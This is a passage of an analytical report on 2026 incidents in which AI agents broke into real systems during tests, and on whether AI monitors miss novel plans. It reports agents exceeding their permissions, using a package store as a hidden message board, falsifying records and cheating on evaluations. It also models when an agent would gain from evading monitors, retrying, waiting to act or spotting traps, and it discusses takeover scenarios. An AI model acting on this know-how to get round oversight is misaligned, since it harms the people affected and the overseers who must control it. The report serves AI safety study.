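Agents also abandoned some plans on their own. One decided against interfering with the scoring process because it estimated that this would help in fewer than 5% of cases and might carry a more than 20% risk of failing its task. Another planned to email a researcher to ask for access to a private dataset, but decided not to after a second agent objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access). However, Wijk and colleagues found that agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task and usually continued anyway.

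### Harm from failed plans

The agents at Hugging Face did not learn how to fool the scorer, as they had wanted to, but they did a good deal of damage, which mattered far more to the company. They ran their own code on 41 of its production machines, gained administrator-level access to one cluster of computers and downloaded four private code repositories. The group gained administrative access across several clusters less than 13 hours after the first agent managed to run code on a single machine.

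Some harm was a by-product of activity largely unrelated to the company. On 4 July, a few days before the attack, agents in an earlier ExploitGym test sent so much traffic through OpenAI's package store that it stopped working, an outage they could cause without a sound plan.

A failed plan can also make a later one easier. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found keys and code that earlier agents had left behind, and used them to regain administrator access to the package store. Stopping the agents that carry out a plan is therefore not enough if others can still get what those agents stole or built.

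The reassuring reading also depends on people shutting an agent down after it visibly fails. OpenAI eventually did so, stopping the ExploitGym tests on 20 July and, by 25 July, halting all training and use of the research model behind most of the attack.

OpenAI had not responded this way to earlier failures. An agent first tried to break through the package store on 8 May, during a training task that it couldn't complete without internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and OpenAI's staff traced the activity to ExploitGym agents that were using the store as a message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. After the outage on 4 July, OpenAI found that agents had taken control of the store. It replaced the store, closed the gap the agents had used and restarted the tests on 7 July. Agents were exchanging messages again the next day. Axios'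 *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as a series of warnings that the company missed or failed to act on.

OpenAI acknowledges that some of these early signals could have led to a faster response, but the leaders responsible for detecting incidents didn't realise at the time what the message board meant. A failed attempt protects people only if somebody recognises it as a sign of something worse, and until then it also gives the agents practice. OpenAI found that the research model had been trained while agents had an unintended message board and internet access, and that some of its training had rewarded similar behaviour.

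### How people found out

No agent reported what was happening in any of these incidents. Wijk and colleagues searched about 1,300 records of individual agents' work and found between three and six agents that had considered alerting a human, but none of them tried to.

Anthropic detected the espionage campaign because the hackers were active for so long. It then took ten days to map the full operation. Hugging Face discovered the July attack, locked the agents out and announced the incident on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents only on 20 July, after an alert about unusual account activity in its research systems.

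AISI noticed its incident on 28 July, three days after the activity began, because of unusual data transfers out of its systems. It opened an investigation within an hour, as Cyber Daily reports, and ended the tests. In the impossible task, a security alert flagged the model's attempt to reach AISI's systems. Conventional security played a large part in exposing several of these plans, because an unusual transfer or login can look suspicious even when nobody understands the agent's purpose.

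The three breaches by Claude stayed hidden the longest. The earliest dated from April, but Anthropic looked for such cases only after OpenAI's disclosure. State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests* (2026) reports that two of the three organisations had not noticed the intrusions. The plans succeeded, and without Anthropic's review they might still be unknown.

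### Cases that nobody has found

Known incidents are a poor guide to how often unauthorised plans succeed, because people notice some outcomes more readily than others. This bias can make the success rate look too low or too high. In a hypothetical case, agents attempt 100 such plans and 40 succeed. If people detect 80% of the failures but only 25% of the successes, they will know of 48 failures and 10 successes, and the success rate will appear to be 17%. If they instead detect 20% of the failures and 75% of the successes, perhaps because successful attacks do visible damage, it will appear to be 71%.

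Anthropic's review is the closest to a systematic count. It covered 141,006 test runs and found six that had led to a breach, four of them at the same organisation, according to the company's post as quoted by Willison (2026). That is about one run in 23,500. This rate doesn't measure how likely Claude is to attack a real target when it can, because runs with no route to the internet had no opportunity to do so. AISI's 10 runs in 122 come from a test that deliberately gave agents internet access, and Pinsent Masons notes that nobody had told the agents what they were forbidden to do there.

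The evidence on Hugging Face is unusually detailed but incomplete. OpenAI set the scope of the outside investigation and could remove non-public information from the published version. The investigators had six days on site and relied heavily on AI systems to read the records, and those systems made errors that took time to catch. The agents had also falsified commands or results in at least 7% of the records. All the falsifications the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but more skilful tampering would have been harder to detect.

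The conditions were also unlike ordinary use. In the OpenAI and AISI tests, the models ran with some safeguards switched off. OpenAI later found that its agents' tendency to compromise outside systems could fall more than a hundredfold when it used the instructions and software from its public products. The incidents may therefore overstate how often agents form such plans in everyday use, but they are still evidence of what happens once an agent has begun one.

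None of the plans came close to causing a catastrophe, and no one has reported an agent attempting to cause one. The plans that succeeded were all break-ins to computer systems, where feedback is fast. The attempt to win over a maintainer, which depended on one person's decision, failed.

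## Do defenders' monitors become unreliable on the same plans?

Conventional security alerts exposed several of the 2026 incidents, but developers also rely on language models as monitors. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes using one frontier agent to monitor another as typical. This reliance may grow. Inc. Russia reports that on 30 November 2026 AISI's leaders wrote to the British prime minister about AI systems that produce more code and experiments than people can check. Companies would then have to leave the checking to other AI systems, and any mistakes those systems missed could affect the next generation of models.

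A monitor of this kind is a learned checker. Its *miss rate* is the share of harmful actions it fails to flag, so a miss is the monitor's version of a false acceptance. If learned checkers do worse on unfamiliar material, a monitor should miss more harmful actions when the plan is of a new kind. A monitor also gets no immediate feedback when it misses a harmful action, whereas an agent can usually detect when a step fails.

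### Few examples of serious harm

Belcamino and colleagues could generate 40,000 planning problems and have VAL confirm a solution to each. Nobody can produce examples of serious harm by AI agents this way, because there are few real cases and no program decides by fixed rules which actions are harmful. Developers have to stage attacks or collect examples by hand.

AISI collected examples by hand for the monitor that looks for cheating in its tests. It revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then estimated the miss rate on cases of cheating that people had identified. AISI treats its counts of cheating as lower bounds, since the monitor may have missed some. The estimated miss rate may also be too low, because it leaves out any form of cheating that nobody has yet recognised, however often the monitor misses it.

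A different problem with staged attacks is that the measured miss rate can depend on the choice of test cases. In *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators*, Griffin, Makins and colleagues (2026) found that this rate ranged from 0.5% to 23% for one monitor that OpenAI had formerly used in its products.

The rarity of harm also limits how sensitive a monitor can be. Anthropic's review of its own tests found breaches in six of 141,006 runs. A monitor that flagged all six and 1% of the harmless runs would raise about 1,410 false alarms, and fewer than one alarm in 200 would be real. Staff who read the alarms will probably ask for a higher threshold. The monitor would then still catch harm that closely resembles known cases, but it may miss a new kind of attack that looks only slightly odd.

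However, a monitor can treat unfamiliarity itself as a warning sign. It can report that an agent is doing something new for this kind of task, even if it can't tell what the agent is doing. An agent checking its own plan gains much less from noticing that the plan is unusual, because it still has to find out whether the plan works. Flagging unusual behavior suits routine jobs such as processing invoices better than research, where useful work is often unusual too.

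### Judging whether a plan is allowed

A monitor doesn't have to plan as well as the agent it watches. Suppose a company asks an agent to correct the spelling on its website, and the agent starts copying the customer database to an outside server. The agent has to know how the company has configured its network and how quickly the staff will react in order to predict whether the copying will succeed. A monitor can tell that the copying is unauthorized from just the original task and a record of what the agent did, so it can flag the plan even if the plan would have failed.

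One finding suggests that models can often make this simpler judgement. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the conditions of AISI's July incident in simulation. Mythos 5 frequently carried out an attack even though, when asked directly in the same situation, it said the attack would harm real people. A second copy of the model, whose only task was to answer that question, might have stopped the first. But finding such an action in a record of several thousand is harder than answering a direct question about it.

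The judgement also gets harder when the limits are vague. In a hacking test, breaking into systems is the assigned task, and a forbidden break-in may differ from a permitted one only in who owns the target.

In other cases, whether an action is out of bounds depends on its consequences. For example, an agent might edit the program that trains a company's next model. A monitor may be unable to tell whether the edit is an improvement or sabotage without predicting how the new model will behave. If so, its task is nearly as hard as the agent's. The argument that monitors have the easier job is therefore strongest for theft and break-ins, where the act itself is forbidden, and weakest for plans that cause harm through permitted acts.

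### What AISI measured

AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines *monitorability* as the degree to which people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. It adds that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026), based on 25 expert interviews and a literature review, concludes that the foundations of current oversight are likely to erode unless somebody acts to preserve them.

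AISI then began to track these foundations in its tests of unreleased models. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, published the results on 2 December. Many of the properties that make agents monitorable were weakening, some of them faster than AISI had expected. A Chinese news account of the report, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), gives these figures:

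| Property | Earlier models | Recent models |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest mathematics problems solved without written working, by the time a strong student would need | About 6 minutes | About 40 minutes (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Ability to leave specified content out of written reasoning when told to | Lower | Higher, but still hard to sustain over tens of thousands of words |
| Share of attempts that got out of a weakly protected simulated sandbox without an alert | Under 15% | 45% (Claude Mythos 5.2); 32% (a model code-named Derwent) |

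A *sandbox* is an isolated environment that restricts what an agent can reach. The monitor in the sandbox test checked the agents' actions but not their reasoning. The models ran without their usual safeguards. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try, so it got out without an alert in about 16% of all its runs.

This figure depends on the agent's skill as well as on the monitor, so it isn't a miss rate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an older agent escapes in 20% of its attempts and the monitor misses 70% of those escapes. The agent then escapes without an alert in 14% of attempts. If a newer agent escapes in 65% of its attempts and the monitor still misses 70% of those escapes, the figure rises to 45.5%, although the monitor is no worse. The reported rise could therefore have come partly or even wholly from agents getting better at escaping. The defender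 is worse off either way, but only a rise in the miss rate itself would support the claim that monitors become less reliable.

One result from the same test supports the reassuring reading. According to 凤凰网, the monitor caught almost all the agents' escape attempts that required the most complex operations. A catastrophic plan would presumably be more complex than any of these.

One likely reason is that a longer plan gives a monitor more chances to catch it. If each suspicious action has a 5% chance of triggering an alert, independently of the others, a plan with 5 such actions triggers at least one alert 23% of the time, and a plan with 50 does so 92% of the time. Real alerts are not independent, because a monitor that misses one suspicious action will probably miss similar ones. Complexity is also different from novelty, since a long plan can be familiar and a short one can be unlike anything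 in the monitor's training data. The result is therefore much stronger evidence about long plans than about new ones. An agent that finds a short plan also avoids the extra chances of detection that a long one brings.

The models may also have behaved differently because they suspected they were being tested. In 96% of runs in one set of pre-release tests, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching. AISI's results on leaving out content come from models explicitly instructed to do so, and the report gives no figure for how often models do this in ordinary use.

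AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when harmful behaviour is hard to hide or takes long reasoning, but it saw no sign that the trends would reverse by themselves. Taylor, who worked on both reports, was more positive about the current state of oversight in a personal comment on *Loss of Oversight*, writing that people can usually catch AI systems that deliberately do bad things. But Taylor also warned that oversight may be in an easy phase.

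### Reasoning that agents don't write down

Much of the decline concerns the *chain of thought*, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers or acts. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations, recommended that developers monitor this text for signs that a model intends to misbehave, but warned that the opportunity might be fragile. The OpenAI study *Monitoring Monitorability* later found that monitors given the reasoning did better than those given only actions, and that longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor.

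*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) quotes OpenAI as reporting "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models" for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. OpenAI added that the model could complete a much wider range of tasks without any chain of thought. AISI's estimate of 40 minutes, compared with 6, is consistent with this. 凤凰网 reports that Google DeepMind also found its Gemini 4 Argon less monitorable than earlier versions.

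How much this matters for a dangerous plan depends on whether the model needs to write out its reasoning to solve the problem, as a person needs paper for long division, or does so from habit. *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* (2026) separated these cases in models trained on mathematical reasoning rewritten in styles unrelated to concealment. After this training, the models revealed less about what they were doing, but side tasks that required a lot of reasoning remained easier to monitor.

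A plan for a catastrophe should need a lot of reasoning, so an agent would probably have to write much of it down, where a monitor could read it. That protection weakens as models do more reasoning without writing it down. A problem that takes a student 40 minutes is still far smaller than a plan that would take a team months. But an agent can divide a large plan into small parts, and it might be able to work out each part without writing down its reasoning.

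*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) found cases where monitoring failed even though the model needed its written reasoning. The researchers don't establish why, and they studied only harmless behaviour as a stand-in for dangerous behaviour.

Developers can recover some of the loss by spending more on computing. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, a weak monitor did better against a strong agent when it had more time to reason, especially when it could also read the agent's chain of thought. A smaller agent that reasoned for longer could match a larger one on the task while being easier to monitor. Asking the agent follow-up questions also helped. These measures make agents slower and more expensive, which competing companies may be reluctant to accept.

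### Missing evidence or poor judgement?

A monitor can fail because it can't read the agent's reasoning, or because it reads a full account of a harmful plan and still approves it. The pessimistic reading concerns the second kind of failure, but most of the recent decline has been in the evidence available to monitors, not in their judgement.

*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) shows how easily people can confuse faithfulness with monitorability. In one of its case studies, a monitor for security problems performed poorly, although other evidence indicated that the model represented the relevant information internally and that it influenced the model's behaviour. In another, a monitor succeeded even though nobody had established that the written reasoning was faithful, meaning that it reflected how the model reached its answer.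 If developers wrongly blame the reasoning for a monitor's failure, they will try to make models write more when they should be improving the monitor.

The two problems can also occur together. When Järviniemi and colleagues examined Mythos 5's reasoning, they often found invalid arguments that the people it was targeting were simulated. A monitor that reads such an argument has plenty of text to assess, but the text supports the wrong conclusion. The researchers suggest this could make monitoring harder. A monitor with good judgement might reject the argument, particularly if it has independent information about the target.

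In AISI's tests for cheating, evidence was often missing. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that all five models cheated at least once in 475 runs each. Some wrote hardly any reasoning for the step where they cheated. When asked afterwards, models both admitted the cheating and called it wrong less than half the time. More capable models did not cheat more often, which AISI attributes to differences in how developers had trained them.

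Several real incidents involved neither problem, because no monitor was reviewing the work closely enough. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* points out that detection took anywhere from several days to months. AISI made real-time monitoring a condition for resuming its riskiest tests only after its own incident. Anthropic says its internal systems would have flagged the July behaviour immediately, according to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. If that is right, an existing monitor could have recognised even a fairly new kind of plan, but Anthropic was judging its own systems after the event.

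A monitor with perfect judgement would not have helped OpenAI in June, when the staff on call let the test continue despite an alert.

These cases show that oversight can fail on new plans. They leave the central claim of the pessimistic reading largely untested, because none compares how well a monitor judges familiar and unfamiliar plans when it has equally good evidence about both.

### Shared blind spots

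If a developer uses one model as the agent and a similar model as the monitor, the monitor may miss exactly the mistakes that the agent makes. Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied how common such overlaps are. Simply counting how often two models agree would be misleading, because two accurate models agree on most questions just by being right. The researchers therefore corrected for accuracy:

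similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is how often two models with the same accuracies would agree if their mistakes were unrelated. Take two models that each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly. They would both be right 81% of the time and both wrong 1% of the time, so the expected agreement is 82%. If they actually agree on 95% of the questions, their similarity is 0.13/0.18, or about 0.72. A value of 0 means their mistakes overlap no more than expected by chance, and 1 means they always agree. The full measure also accounts for the probability each model gives to each answer.

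Goel and colleagues found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves. Lu and colleagues found a similar pattern when models checked solutions. Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models tended to make more similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them. As models improve, it may therefore become harder to find a competent monitor that differs from the agent.

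This matters most to a developer who hopes that each of several monitors will catch what the others miss. If two monitors each miss 20% of harmful plans and their errors are independent, only 4% of harmful plans get past both. That figure rises to 20% if they miss exactly the same plans, in which case the second monitor adds no protection.

However, Goel and colleagues tested models on questions with known answers, and it's unclear how well the result applies to harmful actions. An agent and its monitor could share a false belief about whether a plan will work without sharing a view about whether it is allowed. The harm would go unnoticed only if both overlooked the same forbidden act, which can happen when they rely on the same mistaken picture of the situation. Järviniemi and colleagues found behaviour like Mythos 5's in models from other companies, so a monitor from a different company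 might accept the same bad argument that a target was simulated. But Mythos 5's answers to direct questions suggest that even a similar model can give the right verdict if the monitor's instructions plainly call for one.

One alternative is a weaker monitor from another model family, which may understand less of what a strong agent does but whose mistakes may overlap less with the agent's. Which monitor is better depends on whether the harmful plans are hard to understand or fall into a shared blind spot, which a developer may not know in advance.

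### Permissions and signatures

Defenders also have exact tools that don't need to recognise a plan. An *access permission* is a rule about which account may do what to which file, program or machine. When an agent tries to delete a database, the computer checks whether the agent's account is allowed to delete it and refuses if not. The result doesn't depend on the agent's reasons or on how original its plan is.

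A *digital signature* protects a program or message against changes. The publisher uses a secret key to calculate a long number from the program's contents, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the number fits. If someone alters a single character, the check fails. A computer that runs only programs with approved signatures will therefore reject an agent's own malicious code, even if nobody has ever seen anything like it. (Antivirus companies also speak of "signatures", but mean patterns taken from known malicious programs. Those do depend on recognition, and they miss new programs much as a learned monitor might.)

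Simple rules helped to end some of the 2026 incidents. Hugging Face cut off the attacking agents' access without knowing whose agents they were or what their goal was. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that in AISI's July incident, an alert about a connection through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, led AISI to stop the tests. Before resuming most of its testing, AISI also tightened its controls on which parts of the internet agents could reach, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

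Exact tools have the same limitation as VAL, which can only apply the rules in its domain file. If an agent steals a valid password, the computer correctly finds that the account has permission and lets the agent in. The agents that attacked Hugging Face used leaked credentials in this way. If an agent persuades a maintainer to accept malicious code, the project may publish that code with a valid signature. The software that enforces the rules can also contain flaws. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the Zero Energy network, which the two Astra models took over, was protected in part by signed or encrypted internal traffic.

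Permissions also can't separate good and bad uses of the same right. An agent that maintains a company's servers has to be able to change them, and one that answers customers' letters has to be able to write to people. The company can require a person's approval for some actions, though this causes delay. For the rest, it still needs a monitor to judge how the agent uses its rights.

Strict sandbox permissions and monitoring may work better together than either does alone. In AISI's sandbox test, the 45% figure came from the most weakly protected sandbox, while the monitor caught nearly all the attempts that required the most complex operations. If stricter permissions close the short routes, an agent has to take a longer one, which gives the monitor more to detect. The benefit is smaller if the agent finds a previously unknown flaw, since one such flaw can open a new short route.

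## Which side loses more from the same weakness?

A plan unlike any before it may be harder for an agent to get right and harder for a monitor to recognise. Which side loses more depends largely on how many times the agent can try. The following simple model, made for this report with invented numbers, shows why.

### One attempt or many

Let *d* be the chance that defenders stop an attempt, and *p* the chance that an attempt succeeds if they don't stop it. With a single attempt, the agent succeeds with probability

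(1 − *d*)*p*

Now suppose that the agent can try again after every failure until defenders stop it, which ends its efforts for good. Let *S* be its chance of succeeding eventually. Either the current attempt succeeds, or it fails without anyone stopping the agent, which is then back where it started:

*S* = (1 − *d*)*p* + (1 − *d*)(1 − *p*)*S*

Solving for *S* gives

*S* = (1 − *d*)*p* / (*d* + (1 − *d*)*p*)

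Suppose that defenders stop half of all attempts at a familiar plan and that 1% of the remaining attempts succeed. Suppose also that both rates are ten times lower for a new plan, at 5% and 0.1%.

| | Familiar plan | New plan |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that defenders stop an attempt (*d*) | 50% | 5% |
| Chance that an unstopped attempt succeeds (*p*) | 1% | 0.1% |
| Agent's chance with one attempt | 0.5% | 0.1% |
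| Agent's chance with unlimited attempts | 1.0% | 1.9% |

Before defenders end its efforts, the agent gets on average one unstopped attempt with the familiar plan and 19 with the new one. Each attempt with the new plan is only a tenth as likely to succeed, but the extra attempts more than make up for this. The same loss of reliability is therefore reassuring for plans that an agent can try only once, but worrying for plans that it can repeat. The new plan becomes the better choice only if the agent can make at least 15 attempts.

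Detection also has to fall a long way before the agent benefits. If *p* drops tenfold, the agent gains from unlimited attempts only if *d* drops from 50% to below about 9%. Nobody has measured how far a real monitor's detection rate falls on new plans. Some defences, such as access permissions and alerts about unusual data transfers, work without recognising the plan. If these alone stopped one attempt in ten, however new the plan, the agent would no longer gain from novelty in this example.

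### Failures that people notice

The model assumes that nobody notices a failed attempt unless defenders stop it. That may be true of a program that crashes on the agent's own computer, but not of a failed attempt to seize a power station. Let *v* be the chance that people notice an unstopped failure and shut the agent down. The agent's chance of eventual success becomes

(1 − *d*)*p* / (1 − (1 − *d*)(1 − *p*)(1 − *v*))

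If people notice half of the failures, the agent succeeds 0.7% of the time with the familiar plan and 0.2% with the new one, so novelty hurts the agent again. The two plans are equally good for the agent when *v* is about 5%, so the worrying result in the table holds only if more than about 95% of failures go unnoticed.

One-shot and repeatable plans therefore differ in degree. If *v* is 100%, the agent gets one attempt, and if it is zero, the agent can keep trying until the monitor catches it. An agent can lower *v* by rehearsing parts of a public plan in private, to the extent that it can get useful feedback there.

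### What each side learns

An agent may also improve with practice. Suppose each failed attempt that goes unstopped raises *p* by 0.1 percentage points, so the new plan has a 0.1% chance of working on the first attempt, 0.2% on the second, and so on. With unlimited attempts and no outside notice, the agent's overall chance of success rises from 1.9% to about 21%. The same rate of learning raises its chance with the familiar plan only from 1.0% to 1.1%, because defenders usually stop it after an attempt or two. A poor monitor therefore gives the agent time to learn as well as more chances to get lucky. If the agent can't tell from its failures what went wrong, *p* stays the same.

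Defenders can learn too, but mostly from the attempts they notice. Suppose that whenever they stop one agent, another tries the same kind of plan, up to 20 agents in all. If *d* stays at 5% and *p* at 0.1%, the chance that at least one of the 20 succeeds is about 31%. If each catch raises *d* by 5 percentage points, that chance falls to about 5%. More than a third of the remaining risk comes from the first agent, before defenders have learned anything.

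It is disputed whether real defenders would improve this steadily. In *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith suggests that people might catch AI systems attempting to take over and learn from those attempts. According to *Preparing for a warning shot*, overconfident models may well make such attempts, because AI systems can be very competent in some fields and weak in others.

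*The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* is more sceptical. It argues that people ignore warnings when nothing very bad follows at once, and conclude that others exaggerated the danger. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* adds that nobody can analyse in detail what went wrong inside an AI's mind, because developers grow these systems instead of designing them piece by piece. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* points out that a crisis can make new policy possible, but that governments often adopt whatever is ready and looks easy.

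One participant in a forum debate describes how learning could make matters worse. A developer notices a fault, has to keep using the model, and applies a fix that removes most of the bad behaviour but not its cause. The remaining faults are harder to detect. The developer would then measure a higher *d* on known kinds of misbehaviour, while *d* for new kinds stayed the same or fell.

### Mistakes that repeat

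So far, the monitor has had an independent chance of catching the agent on each attempt. In practice, a monitor that misses one attempt will probably miss a close copy of it. In the extreme case, the monitor always stops some kinds of plan and never stops others. The agent picks one kind without knowing whether the monitor stops it, and makes up to 100 attempts.

| | Familiar plan | New plan |
|---|---|---|
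| Monitor's mistakes are independent | 1.0% | 1.9% |
| Monitor's mistakes always repeat | 32% | 9% |

The monitor's repeated mistakes help the agent enormously with both plans, but more with the familiar one. Once the agent finds a kind of plan that the monitor never stops, detection no longer limits how often it can try, so what matters most is how likely each attempt is to work. The new plan overtakes the familiar one only if the agent can make about 750 attempts. Repeated mistakes are therefore a strong reason to worry about monitors, but not a good reason to think that novelty favours the agent.

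The agent can also repeat its mistakes. The agents that attacked Hugging Face kept acting on a false belief about how a scorer would judge them, and more attempts based on that belief would not have helped. After such a failure, the agent has to change whatever made the plan fail without changing whatever kept the monitor from noticing, and it may not know what either of those was.

### Many agents at once

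If many agents try at once, the result depends on what an alert stops. Suppose ten agents make one attempt each, with the original values of *d* and *p*.

| Effect of an alert | Chance that any agent succeeds, familiar plan | Chance that any agent succeeds, new plan |
|---|---|---|
| Stops only the agent that set it off | 4.9% | 0.9% |
| Stops all ten before any can finish | 0.009% | 0.6% |

In the first row, each attempt is separate, so novelty hurts the agents as it does any one-shot plan. In the second, a familiar plan almost always fails because ten attempts nearly always set off at least one alert. A new plan gets past the monitor all ten times in about 60% of cases, so novelty raises the agents' chance of success more than sixtyfold. When Hugging Face cut off access in July 2026, every agent still attacking lost it together, which resembles the second row. But the agents had already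 done a good deal by then, which a late alert can't prevent.

The table treats the ten agents as independent, which ten copies of one model would probably not be.

Carlsmith distinguishes several ways AI systems could gain what he calls a *decisive strategic advantage*, roughly the ability to disempower all humans if they tried. A single system might gain it alone, or a group might gain it by coordinating, or without coordinating if all its members sought power within the same period. He thinks the last case is easier to prevent when the period is long, because people have time to deal with one system before the next begins.

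Agents could act at nearly the same time without agreeing to. Carlsmith gives the example of a war or natural disaster that makes success more likely for many of them at once. One agent's visible attempt could also prompt others to act if they expected to share in its success, or feared that its failure would lead people to tighten their controls. The attempt could warn defenders, but the other agents might act before defenders had time to learn from it.

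### The argument that humans must succeed first time

The first-try argument starts from the defenders' side. Yudkowsky's *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026) applies it to artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI vastly more capable than people. While an AI is too weak to defeat humanity, people can survive its failures and learn from them. Once it is strong enough, one bad enough failure kills everyone. People therefore have to develop their safety methods before that point and rely on them after it. The two situations differ partly because an AI that reasons well will know whether it has a real chance of winning. Yudkowsky compares this to deciding whether to trust someone with a billion dollars by first lending him ten dollars.

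One of his examples is Viking 1, a NASA probe that landed on Mars in the 1970s. Its designers knew they couldn't repair it by hand, so they built it to accept software updates by radio. In November 1982, an update meant to protect the battery accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The probe could no longer receive a correction, and NASA never regained contact. An AI might similarly disable the monitors and controls that people had counted on to stop it.

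Critics reply that people can gain relevant experience before the first real attempt. Commenters on the essay quoted Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, who expects people to learn a lot beforehand from experiments and trial and error. Sam Marks, another researcher, had suggested that AI systems may start to deceive people before they can do it well. Carlsmith cites the moon landing as a complex task that people got right the first time, after learning enough from similar work with lower stakes.

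Yudkowsky accepts that people can learn from weaker systems but denies that they can learn enough. Mars Observer, a later probe, was lost three days before it was due to enter orbit, even though NASA could draw on earlier missions, ground tests and an excellent knowledge of physics. The best guess is that fuel vapours leaked and built up over eleven months in space, a condition that tests on Earth had not reproduced. This example shows that careful preparation can fail, but not how often. One commenter reasonably objected that the dispute is about how much carries over from weaker AI systems to stronger ones, which the essay doesn't settle.

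Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project makes the argument more precise in a comment. He calls a try "first" to the extent that it differs in important ways from earlier ones, and "critical" to the extent that failure would be unacceptable. Realistic tests make the real event less of a first try, and layers of monitoring make a failure less critical. But Kokotajlo expects several critical tries, because each generation of AI may help to build the next. If two such tries each had an independent one-in-three chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure would be 56%. He also thinks that competition between companies, secrecy and a poor understanding of how AI works make failure more likely than that.

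### The same argument from the agent's side

A hostile AI would also face a first critical try. It could rehearse against weaker targets, but not against the whole world's response to an attempted takeover, and it might not survive a failure. It would have to work out its plan when little was at stake, then rely on it in conditions it had never met.

Another commenter on Yudkowsky's essay made this point using one of its own examples. In 1940, France had only one chance to stop the German invasion, and its defences, including the Maginot Line, failed. But Germany also had only one chance, and its plan worked. Both sides in a war have to succeed the first time, and one of them usually does, so this requirement can't show which side is more likely to win. The commenter still sided with Yudkowsky on AI, because he thinks making a superintelligence safe is much harder than beating an opponent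 who also makes mistakes. *The bullseye framework* argues, more hopefully, that most AI systems at or above human level will be both fallible and beatable.

A single attempt often favours the defenders, because a plan fails if any essential part fails, and defenders may need only one alert to stop it. In a forum debate, a pessimist imagined 24 things changing when AI became able to defeat humanity. People would see early signs of 12 and anticipate another 6, but the last 6 would take them by surprise, and a third of their safety measures would fail. He regarded this as fatal. Another participant objected that if the measures back one another up, having two-thirds of them work should be plenty.

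The two participants assumed different things about how the measures fit together. Suppose there are six measures, each with an independent two-in-three chance of working. The defenders succeed about 9% of the time if all six have to work, and 99.9% of the time if any one is enough. Shared blind spots would lower the second figure, possibly by a lot.

Repeated attempts reverse this advantage. An agent that can retry needs to succeed only once, so defenders have to stop every attempt. But the agent also has to avoid notice every time it fails. When people do catch an agent, they gain less than the agent would have gained by succeeding, because developers can build another agent that causes the same problem, while humanity has no replacement.

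The agent can also choose when to act, whereas defenders have to be ready all the time. Suppose its chance of success grows by a tenth every month, with a 5% monthly risk that people discover or replace it. Waiting a month multiplies its overall chance by 1.1 × 0.95, or 1.045, so it does better to wait. If the monthly risk is 10%, the multiplier is 0.99 and it does better to act now. *Can the AI afford to wait* argues that waiting may well be risky enough to prompt earlier, less capable systems to act. Replacing models often and searching thoroughly for misbehaviour would increase that risk, making early, weak attempts more likely and late, strong ones less likely.

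Defenders have an advantage of their own if they can build convincing traps, situations in which an agent appears to have a real opportunity but doesn't. If half of all apparent opportunities were traps and the agent couldn't tell which ones, *d* would be at least 50% however new the plan was. The agent's chance of success with the new plan and unlimited attempts would fall from 1.9% to about 0.1%. A monitor doesn't need to understand the plan in advance for this defence to work, because the agent shows what it is willing to do when it acts on the trap.

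If the agent can recognise the traps, however, the defenders lose this advantage and may become overconfident, because an agent that behaves well in every trap looks safe. Kokotajlo expects capable AI systems to notice the differences between traps and real opportunities, and some recent models already often consider whether they are being tested. But an agent may still be deterred if it thinks there is a substantial chance that an opportunity is a trap and it has a lot to lose.

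### When each reading wins

The monitor's performance on familiar plans matters a great deal. In the next table, both *d* and *p* again fall tenfold and *p* starts at 1%, but the starting value of *d* varies. Each cell gives the agent's chance of success with the familiar plan, then with the new one.

| Detection of familiar plans | One attempt | Unlimited attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9%, then 0.1% | 8.3%, then 9.0% |
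| 50% | 0.5%, then 0.1% | 1.0%, then 1.9% |
| 90% | 0.10%, then 0.09% | 0.1%, then 1.0% |
| 99% | 0.01%, then 0.09% | 0.01%, then 0.9% |

If the monitor catches only 10% of familiar attempts, its loss of reliability barely helps a persistent agent, because it provided little protection to begin with. If it catches 99%, the same proportional loss makes the agent about nine times as likely to succeed, even with a single attempt. The break-even point for one attempt is a detection rate of about 91%. The reassuring reading is therefore not justified just because a plan gets only one attempt. A monitor with excellent results on known attacks may give people the most misplaced confidence if those results don't carry over to new ones.

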